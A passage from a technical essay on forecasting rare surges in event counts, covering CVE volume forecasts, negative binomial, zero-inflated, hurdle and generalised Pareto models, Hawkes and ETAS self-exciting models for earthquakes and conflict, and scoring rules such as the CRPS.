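Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, explained in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) that the 2025 total ended at the upper limit of the team's range. The team therefore adopted a method that allows asymmetric intervals, which can leave more room above the forecast than below it. Leverett added that discussion of emerging technologies had made the team more comfortable publishing such a wide range.

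The forecast's published upper limit is 1.98 times the median, and the median is 1.98 times the lower limit. The interval is therefore symmetric on a log scale, which suggests a lognormal distribution. If the distribution was lognormal, σ was about 0.42 and the forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 100,000 records, so the outcome was unusual under the forecast but far from impossible.

The year's total may still end outside the interval. Between the end of August and 14 November, it grew by about 540 records a day, judging by counts from Zero Day Clock and CVE.ICU. At that pace it would reach about 123,000 by the end of December, and it will pass the upper limit of 117,673 unless publication slows by more than a fifth. Under a lognormal forecast with these limits, the chance of a total above 123,000 is about 4%. One such year would not prove that the interval was badly calibrated, and FIRST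 has used the new method for only one year.

The interval was so wide that the forecast ruled out very little. Its lower limit was 38% below the total for 2025, although totals had risen every year since 2017. The same lognormal distribution gives about a one-in-three chance of fewer than 50,000 records, while FIRST announced in its headline that the total would pass 50,000 for the first time. Leverett argued that preparing for 30,000 flaws requires a different strategy from preparing for 100,000, but both numbers were inside the interval or close to its edge, so the forecast could not help a security team choose between the two strategies.

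Part of that width was unnecessary. A lognormal distribution that allows for a doubling must allow equally for a halving, and nothing in the recent history pointed to a halving. When the main uncertainty is whether the process will change, a forecaster can instead describe the two cases separately. For example, the forecast might give an 85% chance that publishing continues as before, with 45,000 to 60,000 records, and a 15% chance that discovery speeds up, with 80,000 to 130,000. The 15% would be a judgement, because no past year contains a comparable change. But users could check during the year which case applied, since the first implies an average of at most 5,000 records a month and the second at least 6,700. The average from May to August was about 9,400.

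## Count distributions that leave room for large values

FIRST's interval for 2026 extended too low, partly because of the shape of the distribution used to compute it. Forecasters of event counts have to choose a shape, and the choice matters most for surges because most records contain too few large counts to show that the shape is wrong.

### Poisson and negative binomial

If the expected count for a place next month is 5, the chance of 50 or more events under a Poisson distribution is about 2 in 10^32. The distribution has no parameter for extra variance, so it suits only independent events whose rate the forecaster knows well.

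The negative binomial, which arises when a Poisson rate has a gamma distribution, adds the dispersion parameter α. The probability of y events is

P(y) = Γ(y + 1/α) / (Γ(1/α) y!) × (1 + αμ)^(−1/α) × (αμ/(1 + αμ))^y

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With a mean of 5 and α = 2, the variance is 55 and the chance of 50 or more events is about 1 in 480.

Some analysts use a normal distribution for counts because the software is readily available, but it can underestimate large values. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Forecasting of Risk in Count Processes*, give an example from a century of storm surges at Norderney, a German island in the North Sea. The mean was 1.9 surges per season and the variance-to-mean ratio was 1.7. In the worst 5% of seasons, the expected number of surges was 6.8 under a fitted negative binomial and 5.6 under a normal distribution. The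 negative binomial figure is also uncertain, because when they refitted the model to 1,000 simulated centuries, one refit in ten gave 7.7 or more.

The variance of a negative binomial can also grow in proportion to the mean instead of with its square. The two versions below agree at a mean of 5 but differ everywhere else:

| Mean | Variance if linear (11μ) | Variance if quadratic (μ + 2μ²) |
|---|---|---|
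| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 550 | 5,050 |

At a mean of 50, the chance of 200 or more events is about 1 in 32,000 under the linear version and 1 in 22 under the quadratic one. The linear version makes sense if a busier month just has more clusters of the usual kind. In a Hawkes process, for example, raising the background rate does not change the variance-to-mean ratio over long windows. The quadratic version makes sense if the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate is proportional to the rate.

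The quadratic version can produce badly wrong forecasts at high means. With a mean of 5,000 deaths a month, roughly Ukraine's recent level, an α of 2 implies a 10% chance of fewer than 80 deaths.

### Extra zeros

A zero-inflated model adds a probability π that the count is zero whatever the underlying distribution f would give:

P(0) = π + (1 − π)f(0), and P(y) = (1 − π)f(y) for y above 0

This suits data in which some places or periods cannot have events at all. But it raises the variance by adding zeros, which does little for surges. As Homburg and colleagues note, a zero-inflated Poisson still has the upper tail of a Poisson. The last two distributions here have the same mean and the same variance:

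| Distribution with a mean of 5 | Variance | Chance of no events | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5 | 0.7% | 2 in 10^32 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson (π = 2/3, mean of 15 otherwise) | 55 | 67% | 3 in 10^13 |
| Negative binomial (α = 2) | 55 | 30% | 1 in 480 |

A forecaster who checks only that the variance is right would accept either of them.

A negative binomial with a large α produces many zeros, so a high share of zeros is not enough reason to use a zero-inflated model. With a mean of 5 and an α of about 38, 87% of counts are zero, the same share as in the VIEWS country data. A zero-inflated negative binomial with α = 2 and π = 0.85 has the same mean and share of zeros, but its tail is thinner because π accounts for most of the zeros and α can be smaller. The chance of 500 or more events is about 1 in 53,000 under the zero-inflated model, compared with 1 in 1,700 under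 the ordinary negative binomial.

This is a reason to be careful with fixed cutoffs for adding zero inflation, such as the 65% of zeros that Huang and colleagues used. They also gave α a prior with a mean of 0.1 and less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.5, the value in their own simulation. In series with few events, such a prior pulls forecasts towards the Poisson, which may be one reason counts exceeded the forecasts' upper quantiles too often.

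A hurdle model separates whether anything happens from how much happens. If p is the chance of at least one event, then

P(0) = 1 − p, and P(y) = p f(y)/(1 − f(0)) for y above 0

In a hurdle model, every zero comes from the first part. In a single series with more zeros than f would give, hurdle and zero-inflated models can produce identical probabilities. They differ once predictors are added, because a hurdle model can use one set of predictors for onsets and another for sizes. Mittermaier and colleagues built tree-based hurdle models for their VIEWS entry.

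The second part of a hurdle model is fitted only to nonzero counts. In conflict data, many of those counts come from ongoing wars, so a model without good predictors of size will predict as many deaths for a first outbreak in a peaceful country as for an established war.

### A zero-inflated model of conflict deaths

*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* combines a neural network with a zero-inflated negative binomial. For each of the next 12 months, the network outputs π and the mean μ of the negative binomial part, so the expected number of deaths is (1 − π)μ. The chance of reaching a threshold τ follows directly:

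P(Y ≥ τ) = (1 − π) × P(negative binomial count ≥ τ)

The developers used thresholds of 25 deaths for countries and one death for grid cells. They trained a separate model for each place. Each model has a single dispersion parameter for all months, because one that varied over time became unstable when months with deaths were rare. Each country model has about 888,000 parameters and roughly 400 months of data.

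They compared DynAttn with VIEWS's own forecasts and four other methods, including Prophet, which fits trends and seasons, and LSTM, an older type of neural network. The table shows root mean squared errors in deaths for the year from August 2024:

| Forecasts | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 7 months | 8 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries: DynAttn | 105 | 249 | 404 | 152 | 278 |
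| Countries: VIEWS | 282 | 396 | 531 | 298 | 505 |
| Countries: Prophet | 239 | 465 | 901 | 513 | 305 |
| Grid cells: DynAttn | 4.99 | 26.97 | 50.11 | 7.25 | 10.96 |
| Grid cells: VIEWS | 10.43 | 27.04 | 50.05 | 7.24 | 14.30 |
| Grid cells: LSTM | 8.65 | 27.13 | 49.97 | 7.71 | 14.56 |

DynAttn had the lowest error for countries at every lead time. Its forecasts explained 90% to 96% of the variation one and twelve months ahead. For grid cells, they explained an average of 58%, compared with 25% for Prophet and 17% for VIEWS.

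These averages depend on very few places. If every other forecast were perfect, a single miss of 1,450 deaths would produce an error of 105 across the 191 countries, and a single miss of about 5,700 deaths would produce an error of 50 across the 13,110 grid cells. The deadliest cell, on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, had 8,814 deaths in the whole year. The near-ties at six to eight months, where VIEWS and LSTM sometimes did slightly better, probably mean that all the models missed the same few surges.

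The paper calls DynAttn's exceedance probabilities calibrated, but it only maps them and never compares them with outcomes. The training method also gives some reason to doubt that they are calibrated. Besides the likelihood, the training loss includes a squared error on log(1 + expected deaths), with four times as much weight on months that had deaths. For a place with a 10% chance of 100 deaths and otherwise none, this term is smallest when the forecast is 3.1, although the mean is 10. The likelihood favors a higher forecast, so the result will probably fall between 3.1 and 10.

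### One dispersion parameter or many

A shared α can be wrong for both quiet and violent periods if their dispersion differs. Suppose quiet weeks have a mean of 2 and an α of 0.5, and violent weeks have a mean of 50 and an α of 2. With α = 1 for both, the forecast chance of ten or more events in a quiet week is 1.7%, but the true chance is 0.6%. The forecast chance of 200 or more events in a violent week is 1.9%, but the true chance is 4.6%. The forecasts are therefore too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in violent ones. The errors are reversed if violence is relatively steady once established, as in the Ukrainian example.

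The obvious remedy is to predict α separately for each place and week. Alim (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, using a small neural network to forecast earthquakes in 17 cells, each roughly 300 km across, in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that the network's deviance, which here measures errors in the forecast mean, was 8.6% lower than that of a linear negative binomial regression. In weeks with five or more earthquakes, the network's CRPS, a score for whole distributions, was 12.5% lower.

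Alim has since withdrawn both figures. In the revised paper, most of the network's advantage disappears once the linear model has a separate constant for each cell. The remaining gain of 3.4% is not statistically significant and comes from one week in one cell. The CRPS result rested on only six cell-weeks, four of them in the same cell. Selecting cases by their outcome also favours forecasts that exaggerate. The estimates of α were also unreliable, since they ranked the cells in nearly the opposite order to how clustered their earthquakes were.

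A simpler result held up in the revised paper, which counts only earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more because the catalogue misses many smaller ones. Each model estimates the probability that a cell-week is busy, meaning that it has at least three earthquakes. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of busy cell-weeks. Alim compared this with the actual number, first over 144 weeks up to the end of 2023 and then on data from January 2024 to September 2026, downloaded after the code was final. ETAS is the version of the Hawkes model that seismologists use for aftershocks.

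| Model | Expected busy cell-weeks, first test (6 occurred) | Expected, second test (7 occurred) |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS with Poisson counts | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ETAS with one shared α | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Linear regression with one shared α | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Network with α for each cell and week | 2.0 to 8.6 in five training runs | 5.8 |

The Poisson version of ETAS predicted far too few busy cell-weeks, partly because it leaves out aftershocks of earthquakes that occur during the forecast week. Using one α for all cells and weeks removed most of the shortfall. Predicting a separate α for each cell and week did no better, and did worse for weeks with two or more earthquakes. However, there were only six or seven busy cell-weeks, too few for the test to rank models that predict between four and six.

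A dispersion parameter also cannot correct a bad mean. In January 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake led to 45 events in one cell in a week, whereas the largest count in the training data was 22. The linear regression predicts the logarithm of the mean, so unusually large inputs multiply its forecasts, and it forecast as many as 9,957 earthquakes in a week. Huang and colleagues limit the mean in their regressions to about 22,000, which is too high to have prevented that forecast.

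ETAS made the opposite error and forecast too few earthquakes. It had been fitted to only 30 earthquakes in that cell over 14 years. After the week with 45 earthquakes, it forecast a mean of 0.08 for the next week, when eight occurred. Even with an α of 10, the chance of eight or more would have been about 1 in 33,000.

### Replacing the upper tail

For large counts, each negative binomial probability is close to a fixed fraction, αμ/(1 + αμ), of the one before, so the probabilities fall almost geometrically. With a mean of 5 and α = 2, the fraction is 10/11. The chance of 50 or more events is then 1 in 480, but the chance of 500 or more is only about 2 in 10^22.

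Extreme value theory offers an alternative for the tail alone. For a wide class of distributions, the amount W by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(W > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. As ξ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential, which is the continuous counterpart of a geometric decline. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

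In the running example, we could keep the negative binomial for counts below 50, leave the chance of 50 or more at 1 in 480, and spread that probability over counts of 50 and above using a generalized Pareto tail with σ = 10 and ξ = 0.5. The mean rises by only about 0.02, but the chance of 500 or more events becomes about 1 in 270,000. We could hardly tell the two models apart using data from ordinary months.

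The threshold is hard to choose. Setting it too low makes the approximation poor, and setting it too high leaves few counts to estimate ξ. When most counts are zero, common choices such as the 95% quantile may be zero. *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) calls the choice an unsolved problem and avoids choosing a threshold by fitting one distribution to all the counts. In the simplest model of this kind, P(Y ≤ y) = G(y + 1)^κ, where G(w) is 1 minus the formula above. The extra parameter κ changes the shape near zero but leaves the power law in the tail unchanged.

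*New flexible versions of extended generalized Pareto model for count data* (2024) adds zero inflation, and *Modeling zero-inflated precipitation extremes* (2025) does the same for rainfall amounts. These models don't need an explicit threshold, but ordinary counts influence the estimate of ξ. This helps only if the assumed link between ordinary and extreme counts is right.

### How heavy is the tail of war deaths?

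Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.50 (standard error 0.12). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law to the 51 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that had at least 7,061 battle deaths, and estimated the exponent at 1.53 (standard error 0.07).

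The two numbers look similar but measure different things. Clauset's exponent describes how fast the probability density falls. The chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls with an exponent of only 0.53, which corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9. The table puts both estimates on the same scale and adds one for events within individual wars from *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019).

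| Events | ξ | How much rarer events ten times as large are |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts since the year 1 | 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 1.9 | 3.4 times |
| Events within individual wars | 0.7 | 32 times |

For whole wars, ξ is above 1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean, which is impossible because the world's population is finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data so that the tail ends at the world's population, and calculated what they call the shadow mean. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the population of 2015, it was 37 million, about twice the sample mean of 18 million. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 depending on the threshold, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes a later version of the analysis, gives a ratio of three or more. The case that the sample mean is too low is convincing,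 but the size of the correction is uncertain.

Both estimates depend on a small number of very large wars. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. A simpler calculation with the same exponent and rate of wars gives 37%, and moving the exponent up or down by one standard error changes the second figure to 23% or 55%.

Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by removing up to 10% of the large conflicts at random, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. They also varied the death tolls within the range of historians' estimates, with little effect. These checks are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few random errors. They can't correct a systematic problem, such as historians' habit, which Cirillo and Taleb point out, of combining many separate campaigns into one "Mongol invasions".

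The tail also may not follow a power law. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) groups linked conflict events into chains and compares power-law and lognormal fits to the number of deaths per chain. The lognormal fits slightly better over all the data, but the power law fits better in the tail. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so even when both distributions fit the observed wars, they can give different probabilities for larger ones.

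These estimates are only indirect evidence for monthly forecasts, because a war's death toll depends on how long it lasts as well as how deadly each month is. Estimates of ξ are also much lower for single events than for whole wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that civil wars are generally less deadly than wars between states and include fewer very large ones. Using Clauset's ξ = 1.9 to forecast monthly deaths in a civil war would therefore probably exaggerate the risk of extreme months. A better approach is to estimate ξ from monthly counts pooled across similar conflicts and to report how much the chance of a very large month changes across plausible values of ξ.

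## Models in which counts respond to their own past

A wider count distribution makes a surge more probable in every weekly forecast, including for weeks when a surge is very unlikely. A self-exciting model instead revises its forecast after each event, so it can follow a burst that has begun. It also produces heavy tails without a separate dispersion parameter, because the events it forecasts for next week may trigger more events the week after.

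### From recorded events to a forecast

The intensity λ(t) of a Hawkes process, as described earlier, combines a background rate ν with a kernel g, the extra rate that each past event causes. To estimate ν and g from events recorded between times 0 and T, analysts usually maximise the log-likelihood

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The sum is large if the intensity was high when events occurred. The integral is the number of events the model expects, and subtracting it penalises a model that gives a high intensity all the time.

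Reinhart warns that this function can be nearly flat over large ranges of parameter values, so standard numerical methods may be slow or fail. A common alternative is the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that event j triggered event i, g(tᵢ − tⱼ)/λ(tᵢ), and the probability that event i came from the background, ν/λ(tᵢ). It then re-estimates ν and g with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

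The forecast comes from simulation. The program draws future offspring for the recorded events and adds new background events. It then draws offspring for each simulated event, and offspring for those, until no more fall within the forecast period. Each run produces one possible future. After many runs, the share of futures with at least 100 events is the forecast probability of reaching 100, and the quantiles of the simulated counts are the forecast quantiles.

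Estimating the far tail takes many simulations. Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better*, simulated about five million futures for each test period. They still had to smooth the results, because any count that never appeared in the simulations would otherwise have had a probability of zero.

### A weekly model

Many datasets contain only weekly or monthly totals. A simple model for weekly counts y(t) draws each one from a Poisson distribution with mean

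λ(t) = 1 + 0.4 y(t−1) + 0.5 λ(t−1)

Statisticians call this an INGARCH(1,1) model, an integer-valued relative of the GARCH models of volatility in finance. Replacing λ(t−1) by its own formula, again and again, gives

λ(t) = 2 + 0.4 y(t−1) + 0.2 y(t−2) + 0.1 y(t−3) + …

This is a Hawkes model in discrete time. The background rate is 2 events a week, and each event triggers an average of 0.4 events in the next week, 0.2 in the week after that, and so on. These add up to a branching ratio n of 0.8, so the long-run mean is 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10 events a week.

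Suppose counts and forecasts have both been steady at 10 per week, and then a week has 60 events. The forecast for the next week is 1 + 24 + 5, or 30. The forecast for the week after that is 1 + 0.9 × 30, or 28, and later forecasts are 26.2, 24.6 and so on. The excess over 10 shrinks by a tenth each week. Summed over all weeks after the surge, the excess is 200 events, or four for each of the 50 extra events in the surge week.

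The model reacts strongly to the surge but did not predict it. Its forecast for that week was 10 events, with a chance of about 7 in 10^27 of 60 or more. Replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial with the same mean and a dispersion parameter α of 0.5 raises that chance to about 1 in 5,000, but the forecast still contains no information about when a surge will start.

### Why simulated events must trigger others

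A tempting shortcut for longer forecasts is to calculate the expected rates of 30, 28, 26.2 and so on, and draw an independent Poisson count for each week. This gives the right mean for every week but too little spread. If one simulated week happens to have 45 events, the next week's rate should rise, but with the shortcut it stays at 28. The table compares the two methods for total counts after the week with 60 events:

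| Forecast period | Mean total | Standard deviation, shortcut | Standard deviation, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 30 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Next 4 weeks | 109 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| Next 13 weeks | 279 | 16.7 | 50.2 |

The methods give the same forecast for the next week. Over 13 weeks, a total of 380 is two standard deviations above the mean when the forecast includes feedback, but six when it uses the shortcut.

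If events can trigger others within hours, the shortcut fails even for a single week. This partly explains why Poisson ETAS predicted too few busy cell-weeks in Alim's earthquake study. When Alim simulated the aftershocks within each week, the expected number of busy cell-weeks rose from 0.7 to 5.5, close to the six that occurred. But the simulation also predicted 152 earthquakes in total, while the shortcut predicted 124 and 121 occurred. Adding a single dispersion parameter to the shortcut improved the tail about as much without raising the total, so simulation is not always the better correction when parameters are uncertain.

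### Terrorist attacks in Indonesia

Porter and White also tested a self-exciting hurdle model on their daily counts of terrorist attacks. In the first part of the model, attacks on earlier days raise the chance of an attack. Fitted to the years 1994 to 2000, the model implied that each attack day led to about 0.89 further attack days. Half of these came within 16 days, but the average delay was 38 days because some came much later.

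The second part gives the number of attacks on an attack day. The probability of y attacks is proportional to y^(−s), and s falls for a few days after large attacks. It fell from 3.19 in quiet times to 1.75 when the excitation was strongest, which raises the chance of ten or more attacks on an attack day from about 0.3% to 13%.

Porter and White forecast each day from 2001 to 2007 one day ahead, refitting after each outcome. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, minus the same logarithm for a simpler model. The simpler model gave attack days a constant probability, and the self-exciting model gained 27.0 over it across the seven years. A model with no triggering, only a curved trend and a yearly cycle, gained 21.6, so about four-fifths of the improvement was possible just by following a rate that rose and later fell.

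However, an analyst in 2000 would probably not have chosen that model. Among the models without triggering, the one that performed best on the data up to then had a straight trend, and it lost 18.2 in the test because attacks peaked and then declined. The self-exciting model needed no assumption about the trend.

A self-exciting model of the number of attacks on attack days gained 8.1 over a constant power law. Porter and White attribute this to a change in behaviour, from a few large counts in 2001 to very few days with multiple attacks afterwards. Much of the gain may therefore come from lower forecasts in calmer years, so it is weak evidence that the model anticipates days with many attacks.

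### A missed surge in Bangladesh

Browning, Patten and colleagues fitted discrete-time Hawkes models to weekly event counts from Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka (*Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events using discrete-time Hawkes*, 2024). The data came from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which records protests and riots as well as armed violence. Each combination of country and event type had its own model, with a separate background rate for each region and a kernel that declined geometrically, as in the weekly example above. In some models, events in one region also raised the rate in others. All the models used a zero-inflated Poisson distribution for the counts.

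Browning and colleagues used data up to the end of 2014 to simulate the first three months of 2015. Most of the observed totals fell within the 95% intervals, but the totals for riots, protests and explosions in Bangladesh were well above them. A political crisis had broken out there after a year with little conflict, so past events added almost nothing to the forecast.

The three misses amount to one, because the same crisis caused them all. The long lead time was part of the problem. With weekly updates, the model would still have missed the first violent week but would have raised its forecasts after it. Browning and colleagues also suggest a negative binomial or hurdle model to allow for larger counts.

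Their intervals may have been too narrow for two other reasons. They centred the prior distributions of several parameters on estimates from the same data, which uses the data twice and understates the uncertainty. They also based the intervals on 100 simulations, so the upper limit depended on the highest two or three.

### Earthquakes and the Poisson count test

Seismologists have the longest experience with self-exciting forecasts. In its simplest form, their Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model has the intensity

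λ(t) = μ + Σ K e^(a(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is the background rate, Mᵢ is the magnitude of earthquake i, M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and K, a, c and p are constants. Larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, and their rate declines roughly as a power of time. Nandan and colleagues ran simulations with values typical of California, where one extra unit of magnitude means about nine times as many direct aftershocks and n is about 0.96.

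The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs standard tests of such models. Many of its early tests required only an expected number of earthquakes for each map cell and assumed that the actual numbers were Poisson, which can lead a test to reject a correct model. In the weekly example at its steady level of 10, the 13-week total has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 32. A Poisson test with a 5% error rate accepts only totals of about 108 to 152, so it would reject the true model roughly half the time.

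Seismologists have had evidence against the Poisson assumption for years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) gave negative binomial limits alongside the Poisson ones. In *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing*, Kagan (2016) rejected the Poisson distribution in favour of the negative binomial for most subdivisions of two global catalogues. He also found tails heavier than the negative binomial allows, and proposed smoothed empirical distributions for short periods.

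To measure how much the Poisson assumption worsens forecasts, Nandan and colleagues scored one ETAS model in two ways. One version used the full simulated distribution of counts in each cell, and the other used a Poisson distribution with the same mean. They tested both on California with one-year and five-year forecasts from 1999 to 2016. The full distribution scored better in every test period and for every magnitude threshold.

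The advantage was greatest in years with large earthquakes. In one-year tests that included the 1999 Hector Mine earthquake (magnitude 7.1) and the 2010 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake (magnitude 7.2), the full distribution gained about 4.5 and 5.2 natural-log units per earthquake over a uniform Poisson forecast. The Poisson version of the same model did much worse, and in a few years it was no better than a map of past earthquakes that ignored triggering. The simulations did not predict either large earthquake, but some included earthquakes of that size and their aftershocks.

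The old CSEP score is a Poisson score, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true mean. Nandan and colleagues call it improper because it favours models that assume Poisson counts, which goes too far as a criticism of how it treats the mean. But a forecaster who expects a heavy tail has no way to express that, and a few surges can decide the comparison.

These tests used past earthquakes, although each forecast used only earlier data. Tests on earthquakes that happen after modellers submit their forecasts would give stronger evidence. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that ETAS has done consistently well in CSEP's tests of that kind too, and that agencies in five countries use it. CSEP's newer tests no longer require a Poisson assumption. *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence*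 (2023) describes how modellers can submit a set of simulated catalogues, and the test compares the real count with the simulated counts.

### Neural networks against ETAS

Neural point processes replace the fixed kernel with a network that learns how past events affect future ones. Stockman and colleagues compared five of them with ETAS on earthquakes in California and found that none did better overall. Earlier claims of success were based partly on a Japanese benchmark that treated the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier and left out the months around it. The benchmark also mixed training and test periods, so models could train on aftershocks of the earthquakes they were tested on.

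Only two of the networks, SMASH and DSTPP, could simulate catalogues fast enough for the CSEP tests. Each day, every model simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times. The table shows the percentage of days on which the observed number of earthquakes was consistent with the simulations. For a correct model, this percentage should be about 95% or somewhat higher.

| Catalogue | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
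|---|---|---|---|
| California | 95.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Southern California | 92.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 |
| San Jacinto fault, first catalogue | 95.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Salton Sea | 93.6 | 75.8 | 87.7 |
| San Jacinto fault, second catalogue | 88.3 | 69.3 | 0.5 |

ETAS had the highest pass rate in every catalogue, but a high pass rate does not show that the forecast distributions were right. Stockman and colleagues also measured how evenly the observed counts were spread over the forecast quantiles, and DSTPP did better than ETAS on this measure in three of the five catalogues. A model with a pass rate near 95% can also fail on the days that matter most. All three models performed poorly on the busiest days and initially forecast too few aftershocks after the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake. The ETAS and SMASH forecasts began to improve after a week, while the DSTPP forecasts stayed too low.

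None of the five networks used magnitudes, which put them at a disadvantage. Some also considered only the last 20 earthquakes, so a large earthquake could drop out of their input within hours while its aftershocks continued. The networks did relatively well in quiet periods, when they could follow slow changes, whereas ETAS assumes a constant background rate.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*. They gave a neural network the ETAS forecast along with the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes. For the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy, the combined model predicted the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than either ETAS or a purely neural model when the input included small earthquakes. It also had the best timing scores on the five Californian catalogues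 when the input included the smallest earthquakes available.

These scores measure how well the model predicts the next earthquake from everything recorded up to that moment, which is easier than forecasting a whole day or week in advance. The model predicted magnitudes no better than the standard statistical law. Since an earthquake's magnitude strongly affects how many aftershocks follow, there is little reason to think the model can anticipate the largest surges.

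### When the estimated triggering is too strong

Errors in n matter most when n is near 1, and they show up mainly in long-range forecasts. In the weekly model, suppose an analyst estimates the coefficient 0.4 as 0.5 or 0.55 instead. The table shows the forecasts after the week of 60 events, assuming the previous forecast was still 10:

| Coefficient | Branching ratio n | Next week | 26 weeks ahead |
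|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 36 | 61 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 39 | 180 |

The three models give similar forecasts for the next week. Half a year ahead, one predicts that counts will be almost back to normal, while another predicts three times as many events as in the surge.

An n above 1 cannot last, so a long-range forecast that uses one has to specify what will stop the growth. Forcing n below 1 rules out endless growth but doesn't correct the estimate. Another solution is to have each additional event raise the risk by less. *Reactive Point Processes* (Ertekin, Rudin and McCormick, 2015) did this for fires, explosions and other failures in Manhattan's electrical manholes. In an exploratory fit, one failure immediately raised a manhole's risk to about nine times the normal level, a second failure straight afterwards raised it to about 14 times, and no number of failures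 could raise it above about 18 times.

Such a limit makes sense if there is a physical reason for it, or enough data to estimate it. If the record contains no large surges, the limit is a guess, and a low guess will make the forecasts too low in the next surge.

### Missing events and changing rates

Self-exciting models need complete, current records, which are hardest to get during a surge. After a large earthquake, overlapping seismic waves hide many small aftershocks from the instruments. In a conflict, reports may arrive weeks late. If the record shows only 40 of the 60 events when the weekly forecast is due, the forecast for the next week is 22 instead of 30.

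Analysts can leave out events that are too small to record reliably, but the results of Xiong and colleagues suggest that small events carry information. Including them, however, can make the evaluation misleading. When Alim counted earthquakes down to magnitude 3.0, more than half of them were below the level at which the catalogue was complete. There were then 2.8 times as many busy cell-weeks as Poisson ETAS predicted, compared with 8.3 times as many in the more reliable data, so the incomplete catalogue hid much of the model's failure.

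The edges of a record cause a different bias. If an event's trigger occurred before the record began or outside the region, the model may attribute the event to the background. Reinhart notes that this makes the estimate of n too low. A badly fitted background, as described earlier, tends to make it too high.

A permanent change in the background rate causes lasting forecast errors if the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose independent events begin to occur at a steady 30 a week, while the weekly model keeps its old parameters. Its forecasts for the next week settle at 26, which is too low. Its forecasts for 13 weeks ahead settle even lower, at 14.5, because they revert toward 10 as the horizon lengthens. Seismologists have tried refitting the parameters after a suspected change or letting them vary smoothly over time.

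### What covariates can and cannot repair

An analyst can also let the background rate depend on covariates, outside information such as election dates, weather or news. Unlike past events, covariates can give warning of an onset. Reinhart describes a model of 636 cases of meningococcal disease in Germany in which the background rate depended on population density and the number of influenza cases. Another model used robberies, assaults and other crimes to forecast homicides in Chicago. It identified dangerous places better than models that used only long-term hotspots or only recent crimes.

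Covariates can also represent actions that reduce risk. Ertekin and colleagues included manhole inspections, which temporarily lower the rate of failures. Because the power company schedules many inspections in advance, it can use the model to compare inspection plans.

A covariate has to be very informative for the model to forecast a large surge. In the weekly model at its steady level, the background contributes 2 of the 10 expected events. A warning sign that doubles the background raises the next week's forecast only from 10 to 12. For the forecast to reach 60, the background would have to be 26 times its normal level.

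The information also has to be available when the forecast is issued. Browning and colleagues suggest using topics from newspaper articles, as Mueller and Rauh did, to react faster to outside events. News from December 2014 might have improved their own forecasts for Bangladesh if it already showed rising tension. News from January 2015 could have helped only if they had updated the forecasts during the crisis, since a forecast issued in December would have had to predict that news too.

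## How common scores treat zeros and surges

A good model of event counts gives most quiet places a small chance of a surge. The choice of score strongly affects whether such a model appears to beat a forecast of zero everywhere. The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge used three scores that treat rare surges differently.

### The CRPS and the forecast of zero

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a forecast with the outcome at every possible count. If F(k) is the forecast probability of k or fewer events and y events occur, then

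CRPS = Σ (F(k) − I(y ≤ k))²

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and I(y ≤ k) is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

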